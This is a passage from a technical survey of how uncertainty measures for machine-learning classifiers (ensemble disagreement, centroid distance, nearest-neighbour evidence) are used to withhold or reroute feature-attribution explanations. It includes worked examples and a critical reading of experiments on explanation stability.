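An ensemble of such networks may not solve the problem. Far enough from the training data, each member's entropy is close to 0, so the epistemic uncertainty depends only on how many members predict each class. If eight of ten networks predict "dog" and two predict "cat", the epistemic uncertainty is 0.72 bits. If all ten predict "dog", it is 0, however far away the input is.

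Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig showed in 2020 that a fairly small change prevents complete certainty in binary classifiers. They replace the fixed weights of the last layer with a Gaussian distribution over weights. At a large distance $r$, the average score grows like $mr$, but its standard deviation also grows, like $sr$. A standard approximation then gives the confidence as

$$S\!\left(\frac{mr}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2 r^2/8}}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; S\!\left(\frac{m}{s\sqrt{\pi/8}}\right)$$

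where $S$ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. If $m = s$, the confidence approaches 0.83 instead of 1. If $m = 2s$, it approaches 0.96, which would still look confident to most users. Ebert and colleagues include a related method, the Laplace approximation, but apply it to at most 30 parameters of the last layer to keep it fast.

### Distance to a class centroid

Zhu and colleagues' second measure ignores disagreement. A network turns the input into a list of learned features, $f(x)$, and each class $y$ has a centroid $e_y$, a typical point for that class. The measure compares the input with its nearest centroid:

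$$d_y = \frac{1}{I}\lVert W_y f(x) - e_y\rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathrm{EC}(x) = \max_y \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_y}{2\ell^2}\right), \qquad \mathrm{EU}_{\text{cen}}(x) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{EC}(x)}$$

$W_y$ is a learned matrix that maps the features to $I$ coordinates, and $d_y$ is the squared distance averaged over those coordinates. With a length scale $\ell$ of 1 and a distance $d$ to the nearest centroid, the epistemic certainty (EC) is $\exp(-d/2)$. The uncertainty is its reciprocal, which is 1.28 at $d = 0.5$ and 54.6 at $d = 8$.

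With a length scale of 2, the uncertainty at $d = 8$ is only 2.7. The inputs' ranking by uncertainty stays the same, because each input's nearest centroid doesn't change. A rule that rejects the most uncertain 10% would therefore reject the same inputs, but a rule with a fixed threshold would not.

However, the distance is between learned features, not the inputs themselves. Information about wings does little to help a network separate cats from dogs, so the network may not keep it. If the features it keeps place the airplane close to the dog centroid, the airplane could score 1.28.

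An input can also be near a centroid without being near any training examples. Suppose all the examples of a class lie in a ring at $d = 2$ from its centroid. Each example gets an uncertainty of 2.72, while an input at the centroid gets 1, the lowest possible value. Training normally pulls examples towards their centroid, which makes such a gap less likely.

### Evidence from nearest neighbours

For their third measure, Zhu and colleagues look up the training examples nearest to the input. Their method builds on a classification rule by Thierry Denœux from 1995. It distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of classes, and mass on a larger set represents evidence that doesn't narrow the answer down. The epistemic uncertainty, known as non-specificity, is

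$$\mathrm{EU}_{\text{bel}}(x) = \sum_{A} m(A)\log_2 |A|$$

where $m(A)$ is the mass on the set $A$ and $|A|$ is the number of classes in it. Mass on a single class adds nothing, since $\log_2 1 = 0$. With three classes, a mass of 0.9 on "any class" gives $0.9 \times 1.585 = 1.43$ bits. A mass of 0.1 gives 0.16 bits.

In the usual version of the rule, each neighbour assigns some mass to its own class and the rest to "any class". The further away the neighbour is, the less mass it assigns to its own class. If all the neighbours have the same label, the combined mass on "any class" is the product of their individual masses on it. For example, five close neighbours that each assign 0.37 to "dog" leave $0.63^5 \approx 0.1$ on "any class", while five distant ones that each assign 0.02 leave $0.98^5 \approx 0.9$. As the neighbours get further away, the uncertainty approaches its maximum of 1.585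 bits.

This measure does what Schut and colleagues expect of epistemic uncertainty, and because it uses individual examples, it still works when there is a gap in the middle of a class. But the user has to choose how to measure distance. If a table lists income in dollars and age in years, a $100 difference in income outweighs a 50-year difference in age unless the user rescales the columns. Comparing raw pixels is also a poor choice, since shifting a photograph slightly can change nearly all of them.

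### When disagreement and distance conflict

Disagreement can rank an ambiguous input as more uncertain than one far from the training data, while distance ranks them in the opposite order. Suppose a forest of fully grown trees has learned to tell cats from dogs, and it receives a picture that could be either animal. The two nearest training examples are a cat and a dog, and each assigns 0.9 to its own class. The combination rule discards the contradictory part and rescales the rest, which leaves 0.47 on "cat", 0.47 on "dog" and 0.05 on "either". Every tree labels the airplane "dog", even though all the training examples are far from it.

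| Input | Trees that output "dog" | Variance | Ensemble entropy (bits) | Non-specificity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous pet | Half | 0.25 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Airplane | All | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

A rejection rule based on disagreement would withhold the explanation for the pet and show the one for the airplane, while a rule based on non-specificity would do the opposite. Zhu and colleagues test both kinds of measure under the name "epistemic uncertainty", but a result for one may not hold for the other.

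Distance measures can also rank inputs in ways that surprise their designers. Ebert and colleagues test a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. With a single noise-free training example at distance $r$ and a prior variance of 1, the predictive variance of a common version is

$$1 - \exp(-r^2/\ell^2)$$

With a length scale of 1, inputs at distances of 10 and 20 both score 1 to many decimal places. With a length scale of 10, they score 0.63 and 0.98. Unlike the length scale in the centroid measure, this one can change how the inputs rank when there are many training examples, because it determines how many of those examples count as nearby.

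Ebert and colleagues tuned the length scale and other settings to separate their test sets. They trained their network on swirling flow behind a cylinder, then gave it weaker swirls from further downstream, the smooth flow between two parallel plates, and random noise. The Gaussian process was more uncertain about the smooth flow than about the noise, which they had expected to be the most extreme shift. This happened because the network's compressed representation placed the smooth flow further from the training data. The measure depends only on distances in that representation, so it can rank inputs differently from a physicist, who would probably call the noise stranger.

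### What ensemble disagreement depends on

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) argues that ensemble disagreement reflects how the members were trained rather than what the data leave undetermined. The argument rests on two mathematical results, one in which disagreement vanishes and one in which its size is arbitrary.

Disagreement vanishes when all ensemble members learn the same cautious prediction. In Young's example, the label of a new input is 1 with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and the training data don't show which. The correct epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits, as in the first row of the ensemble table. But networks that train on many random versions of this problem do best by outputting 0.5, so they all converge on it, as in the second row. In Young's experiment with eight networks, the measured epistemic uncertainty fell from about 0.33 bits early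 in training to 0.0005 bits at the end.

That example describes networks that learn from many simulated datasets. Most ensembles in research on explanations train on a single dataset, which is closer to Young's other result. It concerns linear models with more weights than training examples, whose initial weights are random with standard deviation $\alpha$. Training changes the weights only in directions that occur in the data. The variance across members at an input $x$ is therefore

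$$\alpha^2 \lVert P_N x\rVert^2$$

where $P_N x$ is the part of $x$ that is perpendicular to every training example. Doubling $\alpha$ quadruples the disagreement everywhere, although the data haven't changed. In experiments with 256 models, the formula matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%.

Young treats this as a failure, and it is one for anyone who wants a meaningful absolute number. But if the prior for the true weights is Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau$, the correct variance is $\tau^2\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$, which puts the inputs in exactly the same order as the formula does. The value of $\alpha$ therefore would not affect a rule that rejects a fixed share of inputs.

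The formula also shows that such an ensemble can miss inputs far outside the training range. In the two-sensor example, every training input is a multiple of (1, 1). A failed sensor gives (1, 0), which has a perpendicular part of (0.5, −0.5) and a variance of $0.5\alpha^2$. But the reading (3, 3) has no perpendicular part, so its variance is 0, even though it is three times higher than anything in the training data.

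### The dispute over separating the two uncertainties

In their blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025), Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci conclude that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty cannot be separated exactly. They cite a comparison of twelve methods by Mucsányi and colleagues. For every method, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 would mean that both put the inputs in the same order.

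A high correlation between epistemic and aleatoric estimates undermines any scheme that uses each for a different decision. Zhu and colleagues, for example, use epistemic uncertainty to decide whether to reject an explanation and aleatoric uncertainty to choose between attributions and counterfactuals. A rejection rule could still be useful despite the correlation, since both estimates might rise where data are missing.

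The correlation also contradicts the common view that only epistemic uncertainty increases for inputs outside the data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* criticises an influential 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal for stating that "Aleatoric uncertainty does not increase for out-of-data examples". It argues that the standard entropy difference only estimates how much uncertainty would disappear with unlimited further data. This estimate can be very inaccurate when there is little data, because the members' own entropies may be far from the values they would reach with more.

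Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, describe another way the split can fail. Disagreement measures how much the members' predictions vary around their average, but not whether that average is right. Suppose the correct value is always 1 and every member predicts 0.4. The disagreement is 0, although every prediction is off by 0.6. If the members also estimate the noise in the data, their estimate of its variance is 0.6² = 0.36, so the shared error is counted as aleatoric uncertainty.

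The demonstration uses a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks that start from different random weights. The networks had to learn a curve with rapid oscillations and almost no noise on the left, and a simple shape with a lot of noise on the right. The left 40% of the range received only about 18% of the data on average. The networks missed some of the oscillations there, yet their epistemic uncertainty stayed low and their aleatoric estimate was too high. This is a clear counterexample to the expectation that epistemic uncertainty rises where data are sparse, because the region was both hard to learn and poorly covered.

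Jiménez and colleagues add that each method captures only some of the reasons models vary. Varying the random starting weights shows the effect of chance in training, but not the effect of having collected a different dataset. They list distribution shift as a separate source of epistemic uncertainty.

Young's objection concerns the definition of epistemic uncertainty. In one example, all the training data come from a region where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, every label is the same, but nobody knows whether it is 0 or 1. The standard measure gives 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty for the second region. More data from the first region never reduces this uncertainty, so it isn't epistemic under the textbook definition, even though a single label from the second region would remove it.

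Young proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere would reduce. The classifier's uncertainty about the airplane is of the second kind, since more photographs of cats and dogs would not reduce it.

Defenders of the distinction reply that it was always relative. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Sale and colleagues (2026) argue that which uncertainty counts as reducible depends on what the modeller can change, such as the amount of data, the features or the type of model. On this view, the critics have found faults in particular formulas, not in the distinction. *JUCAL* (2026) similarly emphasises a point the rival definitions share, that someone who knew the true class probabilities for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several classes were still possible.

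This defence is reasonable, but the measures can still be misleading. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* accepts that the terms are meaningful once the setting is precise, but demonstrates the problem in experiments. In one, a network trained on few examples was overconfident, and more data made it both more uncertain and more accurate. In another, networks with only one or two hidden units stayed too uncertain however much data they had. This excess uncertainty looked aleatoric, but it disappeared when the networks were made wider.

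*Subjective Risk Decomposition* therefore adds a term for how far the average prediction is from the true probabilities. This term would be large for the ten networks that all label the airplane "dog", but nobody can compute it for a new input because the true probabilities are unknown.

Kirchhof and colleagues recommend starting from the task instead of looking for one correct measure of epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) support this in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, showing that the usual epistemic scores are not optimal for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Kirchhof and colleagues also describe methods for systems that may decline to answer. These methods first check whether the input is too far from the training data, then check the classifier's own uncertainty, and either check can block the prediction. Two similar checks for explanations could catch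 both the airplane and the ambiguous pet, provided the distance measure places the airplane far from the dogs.

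## Rejecting or rerouting explanations when uncertainty is high

When an input has a high uncertainty score, Zhu and colleagues withhold the explanation. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest either skipping the explanation or devoting more computation to it.

### Withholding the explanation

The procedure that Zhu and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. Estimate the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty of the prediction.
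2. If the epistemic uncertainty is high, withhold the explanation and tell the user that the model lacks training.
3. Otherwise, if the aleatoric uncertainty is high, show a counterfactual.
4. If both are low, show a feature attribution.

They check epistemic uncertainty first because they expect explanations to be irrelevant where data are missing. They also note that high epistemic uncertainty means the true aleatoric uncertainty can't be estimated precisely, so the choice between a counterfactual and an attribution would rest on a poor estimate.

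If only the aleatoric uncertainty is high, the input probably lies among many training examples of mixed classes. Small changes to the input could then flip the prediction, and an attribution might need many features to be informative. A counterfactual should be easier to use, because an example of another class is probably nearby. If both uncertainties are low, the input probably lies well inside one class. The nearest counterfactual may be far away, but a short attribution should be fairly stable.

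The counterfactual step can fail because it selects a training example by its label rather than by the model's prediction. Suppose a bank's model decides by majority vote among the seven most similar past applicants, and four of a new applicant's seven were refused. The model refuses the loan, and the counterfactual is the nearest past applicant who was approved. But most of that person's neighbours may also have been refused, in which case the model would still refuse someone with the same details. This is most likely where the classes mix, which is where the procedure uses counterfactuals. Choosing only examples that the model assigns to the other class would fix the problem.

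A user who gets the message that the model lacks training still sees the prediction. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* argues that a model should abstain, withholding both the prediction and the explanation, when it can't explain the prediction satisfactorily. Abstaining seems more consistent for the airplane labelled "dog", since the label has no more support than the saliency map.

### Checking uncertainty before explaining

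Mikriukov and colleagues compare epistemic uncertainty with a threshold before computing any explanation. If it is below the threshold, an explanation method that needs little computation is enough. If it is at or above the threshold, the system defers the input without explaining it when computing resources are limited, or sends it to a slower and more thorough method when every input needs an explanation.

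They check uncertainty first to save computation. Testing whether an explanation is stable or faithful means producing it and then running the model many more times. If $m$ is the number of model runs for an uncertainty estimate, $d$ the number for an explanation, and $\nu$ the share of inputs deferred, the cost relative to explaining everything is

$$q = \frac{m}{d} + (1-\nu)$$

With 50 dropout passes per input to estimate uncertainty, 5,000 altered copies per LIME explanation and half the inputs deferred, the computation is 50/5,000 + 0.5 = 0.51 of that needed to explain every input. Skipping half the inputs at random would take 0.50, so using uncertainty to choose which half adds 0.01. For a random forest, the added computation is close to zero because making a prediction already runs every tree.

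The uncertainty check can take more time than it saves when explanations are quick to compute. SmoothGrad, a saliency method, averages the gradients of perhaps 20 noisy copies of an image. Even if each gradient takes as long as three ordinary passes, running 50 dropout passes adds 50/60, or 0.83, of the time needed to explain the image. Deferring half the images would then take 1.33 times as long as explaining all of them without the check. Mikriukov and colleagues likewise warn that filtering may add needless complexity to TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models.

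Their formula covers only deferral. For rerouting, suppose the inexpensive method takes $c$ runs and the thorough one takes $d$. The cost relative to using the thorough method everywhere is then

$$q_{\text{reroute}} = \frac{m}{d} + \nu + (1-\nu)\frac{c}{d}$$

With $c = 500$ and the other numbers unchanged, flagging 10% of inputs costs 0.20 and flagging 90% costs 0.92. Flagging more inputs lowers the cost under deferral but raises it under rerouting.

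Mikriukov and colleagues warn that using a random forest as a stand-in for gradient-boosted trees may lead to unreliable decisions where the two models' boundaries differ. For example, if every tree in the forest votes to refuse a loan that the boosted model approves, the variance is 0 and the explanation of the approval passes the uncertainty check. Flagging every input on which the two models predict different classes would catch this case with little extra computation.

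In some of their experiments, Zhu and colleagues also measure uncertainty with a different model from the one they explain. On tabular data, they explain a nearest-neighbour classifier but take their entropy measure from a random forest.

### When a more thorough explanation helps

Rerouting an input to a more thorough explainer makes sense when the explanation is poor because the first explainer used too few samples, since extra computation will improve it. Deferring makes more sense when training examples are missing, because a more thorough explainer will only describe the same unsupported output more precisely.

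The earlier two-sensor example shows the second problem. Models A and B got different explanations when one sensor failed, even though the Shapley values were exact. A slower method therefore could not have reduced the difference.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, show how extra samples solve the first problem. Their versions of LIME and SHAP give each feature score a credible interval, a range that should contain the true score with a chosen probability. They prove that the scores converge and the intervals shrink to nothing as the number of altered copies grows. After $S$ copies, the number still needed is approximately

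$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar{\pi}\,(W/z)^2} - S$$

$s^2$ is the squared error of the local linear model, $\bar{\pi}$ is the average weight of the copies, with copies closer to the input given more weight, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. $W$ is the acceptable width, measured from the centre of the interval to one end. With $S = 200$, $s^2 = 0.02$, $\bar{\pi} = 0.5$ and $W = 0.02$, about 1,340 more copies are needed. Halving $W$ raises this to about 5,950.

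For different images of the digit 4, the number of copies needed at stricter levels ranged from about 200 to 20,000. A system could therefore use this formula to decide which inputs need extra computation. But more copies don't fix every error in LIME. If the model's output curves sharply near the input, a linear approximation remains poor however many copies LIME uses.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, also reroute inputs, but according to the explainer's uncertainty instead of the model's. Their fast explainer is a network trained to predict Shapley values in one forward pass. To estimate its uncertainty, they either train 20 such networks with different random seeds and measure how much the predicted values vary, or train another network to predict the explainer's error. Inputs with high uncertainty get a weighted average of the fast explanation and a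 slower sampled one.

On census data, the mean squared error was below 0.003 for the half of the inputs with the lowest uncertainty and 0.014 for all inputs. Replacing the uncertain explanations with sampled ones increased the error on two of four datasets, because there were too few samples and the results were noisier than the network's predictions. The weighted average reduced the error on all four.

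Monteiro Paes and colleagues measure an explanation's error against high-quality Shapley values for the same model. A lower error therefore means that the explanation describes the model more accurately, but not that it is better supported.

Mikriukov and colleagues test deferral and infer from the same results that rerouting should also help. The results show that uncertain inputs have unstable explanations, but not that a slower method would stabilise them. Rerouting could plausibly help if the model's output is irregular where epistemic uncertainty is high, because LIME would then need more samples there.

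### Choosing the threshold

Zhu and colleagues plot the share of explanations that each possible threshold would reject, but they do not recommend a threshold. In one experiment, they remove the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty. Mikriukov and colleagues use percentiles of the inputs they are filtering, and describe the rejection rate as an "engineering knob" that needs adjusting for each dataset.

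A threshold recomputed as a percentile of incoming data rejects the same share of inputs whether or not the data have shifted. Suppose a hospital sets its threshold at 0.2, the 90th percentile of uncertainty on its validation scans, and then buys a new scanner that pushes 60% of scans above 0.2. A fixed threshold would withhold 60% of the explanations. A recomputed 90th percentile would withhold only 10%, so half of all scans would come with explanations that the fixed threshold would have blocked. It would also withhold 10% in a month with no unusual scans.

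If the hospital fixes the threshold on validation data, it can also use the rejection rate to detect shifts. A jump from 10% to 60% suggests that something has changed. This works only if the uncertainty measure rises under the shift. The variance across logistic regression models, for instance, can decrease far from the training data, and the threshold would then reject fewer inputs than usual.

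A percentile computed once on validation scores and then kept fixed does not depend on arbitrary choices of scale, such as the length scale in the centroid measure, provided the hospital computes the new scores with the same settings. Recomputed percentiles have the same advantage. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use a fixed percentile. For a desired share $\alpha$ of explanations that take little compute, they set the threshold to the smallest value such that at least a share $\alpha$ of the calibration inputs score at or below it.

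With a fixed threshold, the workload can change suddenly. If radiologists review every rejected case, they might manage 10% of scans but not 60%. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* suggests setting the threshold so that the rejection rate on validation data matches either what users can handle or the share of poor explanations in the training set. Matching the share of poor explanations requires someone to label explanations as good or bad. It also determines only how many explanations to reject, so the rule can still reject the wrong ones.

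### Showing the uncertainty instead

A system could also show every explanation together with its uncertainty. In an example from Slack and colleagues about a criminal defendant, the intervals for several features overlapped when the explanation was based on 100 altered copies of the defendant's data, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000 copies, being female clearly had the largest effect. Across their datasets, 95% intervals based on 100 copies contained the scores from 10,000 copies between 88% and 98% of the time.

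These intervals measure only how well the explainer has approximated one model, so with enough samples they would be as narrow for the airplane as for an ordinary dog. *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* objects to relying on one model because many may fit the same training data equally well.

Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, instead construct intervals for the explanation that the best possible model would give. One of their methods collects all models whose training loss is close to the minimum and reports the lowest and highest score that any of them gives a feature. In the two-sensor example, every weighted average of models A and B fits the training data perfectly, which gives these results:

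| Input | Predictions across these models | Score for $x_1$ in model A, with unlimited samples | Scores for $x_1$ across these models |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 2.5 | 0 to 2.5 |

A rejection rule based on disagreement between predictions would flag only (1, 0), although the intervals across models show that the data don't determine the explanation in any of the three rows. These intervals don't identify which inputs lack training examples, because $x_1$'s share of the credit can range from none to all at the well-covered input (0.8, 0.8) as well as at (3, 3).

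Marx and colleagues also give a reason to expect wide intervals for rare inputs. A flexible model can drastically change its output for one rare input without changing its other predictions, so the loss hardly changes. In a related experiment, they trained networks on 10, 100 and 1,000 handwritten digits and explained the same picture of a 2 each time. The intervals narrowed as the training set grew and were negligible by 10,000 examples.

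Training an ensemble and reporting the spread of its explanations may not be enough. In an artificial test with two almost identical features, Marx and colleagues found that intervals built this way contained the correct score only 51% of the time, against a target of 95%. Their own methods reached at least 95%, but one produced intervals about four times as wide as the others, and a Bayesian one fell to 75% when its prior assumptions were wrong. The methods' guarantees also assume that the model class contains the true model. That assumption fails for the airplane, because every model in the class must answer "cat" or "dog".

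As with attributions, the right kind of interval depends on its purpose. The intervals from Slack and colleagues suit auditing one model, while those from Marx and colleagues suit using a model to learn about the world.

### What users do with the warning

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) argues that explaining a prediction when the model is highly uncertain may convey false confidence, which is a reason to withhold the explanation. In *Explainability and uncertainty*, Salvi, Seoni and colleagues (2025) argue for showing explanations with their uncertainty in health care, and expect this to reduce over-reliance on the model. They acknowledge that clinicians can find uncertainty measures hard to interpret and use. Clinicians would probably struggle more with an interval for every pixel of a scan.

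Testing these expectations requires experiments with users, but Löfström and colleagues found that most studies of uncertainty-aware explanations overlook how people perceive the explanations. They do not settle whether users should trust an explanation less when epistemic uncertainty is high or when aleatoric uncertainty is high.

Slack and colleagues asked 31 people to identify handwritten digits after hiding the pixels that an explanation ranked as most important. They misidentified 30.7% of the images when the pixels came from the new method's most certain explanations, and 25.7% when they came from ordinary LIME. This suggests that the new method found somewhat more informative pixels. The experiment didn't test whether people make better decisions when they see an uncertainty interval.

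*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* provides more direct evidence about which explanations people would want withheld. Participants rated SHAP explanations for 1,050 predictions of whether a soccer shot would become a goal, with five people rating each. AUROC measured how well different rejection rules separated highly rated explanations from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule based on distance from the training data scored 0.39, one based on the model's confidence scored 0.46, and one trained on earlier ratings scored 0.64.

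A score of 0.39 means people tended to prefer the explanations for shots further from the training data, the opposite of the assumption behind distance-based rejection. But the shots all came from top European leagues in the same season, so few were likely to be far from the data. The participants also judged whether an explanation made sense to them, which is closer to plausibility than to support, so an explanation could get a high rating even if no training example resembled the shot.

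## Whether explanations get worse as epistemic uncertainty rises

A rule that withholds the most uncertain explanations helps only if those explanations are worse than the others. The soccer ratings gave little sign that they are, but the ratings measured which explanations made sense to people. Stability is easier to test because nobody has to judge the explanation. Mikriukov and colleagues ran many stability tests and a few tests meant to measure faithfulness.

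### Adding noise to the inputs

Mikriukov and colleagues used four public tabular datasets. One is the wine dataset described earlier. The others contain measurements of seven varieties of dry bean, measurements of two varieties of rice, and *E. coli* proteins in eight classes, the last with only 51 test examples. On each dataset they trained logistic regression, a random forest, a neural network and two kinds of gradient-boosted trees. They explained the predictions with SHAP, LIME and several gradient methods.

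They then corrupted up to 100 test inputs per dataset in three ways. They added random noise ranging from 1% to 200% of a feature's standard deviation, deleted between 1% and 50% of the values and filled the gaps with medians, and shuffled between 1% and 25% of the features across inputs. For the neural network, they also used adversarial attacks, which search for small changes that alter the prediction.

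To measure stability, they ranked the features by the size of their scores before and after the corruption, and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{d(d-1)/2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $C$ is the number of feature pairs that keep their order and $D$ is the number that swap. If three features go from the order A, B, C to B, A, C, two pairs keep their order and one swaps, so $\tau$ is 1/3. An unchanged ranking gives 1 and a reversed one gives −1.

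At each corruption strength, they averaged $\tau$ and epistemic uncertainty over the inputs, then computed the rank correlation between the two averages across strengths. A correlation of −1 means that average stability fell whenever average uncertainty rose.

A correlation below −0.6 counted as strong, and nearly all combinations of dataset, model, explanation method and corruption met that standard. Correlations were stronger for SHAP than for LIME, and weaker on the protein data than on the other three tables. They were weakest for shuffled features, where they often did not reach −0.6. Of the corruptions, shuffling most resembles the failed sensor in the earlier example, since each value stays ordinary while the combinations become strange. The amounts of corruption were also small, as 25% of the seven features in the rice data is less than two features.

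These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because noise raises uncertainty and also disturbs explanations. Two averages that both follow the noise will correlate with each other even if uncertainty reveals nothing about which explanations are unstable. Here is a made-up case with two inputs:

| Noise | Input A: uncertainty, stability | Input B: uncertainty, stability | Average: uncertainty, stability |
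|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.02, 0.90 | 0.04, 0.96 | 0.03, 0.93 |
| Medium | 0.06, 0.70 | 0.08, 0.76 | 0.07, 0.73 |
| High | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.12, 0.56 | 0.11, 0.53 |

Across noise levels, average uncertainty and average explanation stability have a correlation of −1. Yet at every noise level, the more uncertain input has the more stable explanation, so a rule that rejects the more uncertain input would withhold the wrong explanation.

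Each correlation also rests on very few points. Noise, missing values and shuffling each had seven strengths, two of the attacks had four, and the last attack had three. With three points, a rank correlation below −0.6 can only be −1, and two unrelated lists of three numbers are in exactly opposite orders one time in six.

The test on images has the same weakness. Mikriukov and colleagues trained a network to classify photographs of tomato leaves as healthy or as having one of two diseases, then added noise at seven levels, including none, to 100 test photographs. At each step up in noise, average uncertainty rose and the average similarity between the clean and noisy saliency maps fell, which gives a correlation of exactly −1 for both explanation methods. They also show saliency maps for individual leaves, which highlight veins or diseased patches when uncertainty is very low but are diffuse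 when it is high, even before any noise is added. These maps are closer to the evidence a rejection rule needs, but they are a few chosen examples.

The correlations could still be useful for monitoring. If a hospital's scanner starts producing noisier images, average uncertainty will probably rise as explanations become less stable, and an engineer could act on that rise without knowing which individual explanations are bad.

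### Comparing inputs at the same noise level

Mikriukov and colleagues recognise that the averages don't show whether this holds for individual predictions, so they ran a test that is better for that purpose. They measured the forest's uncertainty on clean wine, bean and rice inputs, divided the inputs into three equal groups by uncertainty, and drew 50 from each. They then added the same amount of noise to every group, repeating this with ten random seeds. On all three datasets and at all three noise levels, SHAP rankings were most stable in the low-uncertainty group, slightly less stable in the middle group and much less stable in the high-uncertainty group.

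Noise can't explain that pattern, since it was the same for everyone. The pattern is the paper's best evidence that epistemic uncertainty, at least when measured with a forest, predicts which explanations will change.

To test a rejection rule, they took 500 test inputs from each dataset at ten noise levels, which gave 5,000 cases per dataset. They called an explanation stable if its $\tau$ was at least 0.7. For wine, which has 11 features, that means at most 8 of the 55 feature pairs change order. When the rule withheld explanations for the more uncertain half of cases, 73.5% of the remaining explanations were stable for wine, 99.6% for beans and 100% for rice.

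Those numbers mean little without knowing how many explanations were stable to begin with. Mikriukov and colleagues don't list that share, but it follows from their results. Let $k$ be the share of explanations that the rule keeps, $p$ the share of those that are stable (precision), and $r$ the share of all stable explanations that it keeps (recall). The stable explanations it keeps make up $pk$ of all cases, and also $rb$, where $b$ is the share that were stable at the start. So

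$$b = \frac{pk}{r}$$

For wine this is 0.735 × 0.5 / 0.570, or about 64.5%. The same calculation gives 81% for beans and 88% for rice. The rule therefore raised the stable share by 9 percentage points for wine, 18.5 for beans and 12 for rice.

The same arithmetic, applied to the results for five different rejection rates, gives the share of stable explanations at each level of uncertainty:

| Inputs ranked by uncertainty | Wine | Beans | Rice |
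|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% to 30% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% to 50% | 66% | 99% | 100% |
| 50% to 70% | 57% | 97% | 99% |
| 70% to 90% | 51% | 54% | 72% |
| Highest 10% | 62% | 10% | 33% |
| All inputs | 65% | 81% | 88% |

On beans and rice, high uncertainty identifies unstable explanations. Only a tenth of the explanations for the beans with the highest uncertainty were stable. But rejecting half of these inputs withholds too many explanations, since 63% of the withheld bean explanations and 75% of the withheld rice explanations were stable. Withholding explanations for only the 30% of beans with the highest uncertainty would have removed 96% of the unstable ones.

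On the wine dataset, the most uncertain 10% of inputs were almost as likely to have stable explanations as the average input, although inputs with very low uncertainty were more likely to have them. Withholding explanations for only the most uncertain 10% would therefore have barely increased the proportion that were stable.

Even the results for beans and rice probably overstate somewhat how well the rule works. Mikriukov and colleagues measured uncertainty on the noisy inputs and pooled all ten noise levels, so the rule could score higher by keeping the less noisy cases. Noise would vary less at a hospital with a single scanner, so the rule would benefit less from this effect there.

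Changing the model and the explanation method can reverse the effect. With a neural network, dropout uncertainty and LIME, the average $\tau$ on wine was 0.747 for all explanations. It fell to 0.729 after rejecting 30% of them, 0.725 after 50% and 0.722 after 70%. Mikriukov and colleagues reasonably describe this as nearly constant, since the difference is small compared with the spread between inputs. But $\tau$ fell at every step, when rejection was meant to raise it. The rejected 70% had an average of about 0.758, so they were slightly better than the explanations a user would have received. The same combination improved stability from 0.635 to 0.712 on beans and from 0.751 to 0.828 on rice.

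Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the difference to how much uncertainty varies between inputs. They divide its standard deviation by its mean, which gives 0.50 for the forest on wine, 1.57 on beans and 1.44 on rice. If a model is about equally uncertain everywhere, its uncertainty can't separate good explanations from bad ones. They suspect that subjective quality scores keep the uncertainty high for nearly every wine. The ratio would be a simple check to run before adopting a rejection rule, although three or four datasets are too few to establish what value is high enough.

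### Missing data or a nearby decision boundary

A forest's trees also disagree where classes overlap, so the unstable explanations could come from inputs near a class boundary rather than inputs with little training data nearby.

We have good reason to expect explanations to be unstable near a model's decision boundary. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi et al., 2024) describes two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium intake who receive the same diagnosis from a model. If the boundary between "ill" and "healthy" zigzags near them, the gradient can make cholesterol the top feature for one patient and sodium the top feature for the other. With a smoother boundary, both patients get the same top feature.

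They turn this into a measure of how much one explanation reveals about another nearby. For two points $m$ and $m'$ on the boundary, the similarity is

$$k(m, m') = \exp\left[-\lambda\, d_{\text{geo}}(m, m')\right]$$

where $d_{\text{geo}}$ is the distance travelled along the boundary and $\lambda$ sets how quickly similarity falls. With $\lambda = 1$, two points joined by a straight stretch of length 1 have a similarity of 0.37. If the boundary winds so much that the journey takes 3 units, the similarity is 0.05. For ordinary inputs, Hill and colleagues average this over boundary points, giving more weight to those close by. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula, so a winding boundary in a crowded region counts as a source of uncertain explanations too.

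Missing data may well cause winding boundaries, so both accounts could be true. Telling them apart would require comparing inputs that are equally close to a boundary but have different numbers of training examples nearby, which Mikriukov and colleagues didn't do.

The way they measured stability may also favour confident predictions. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction:

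$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

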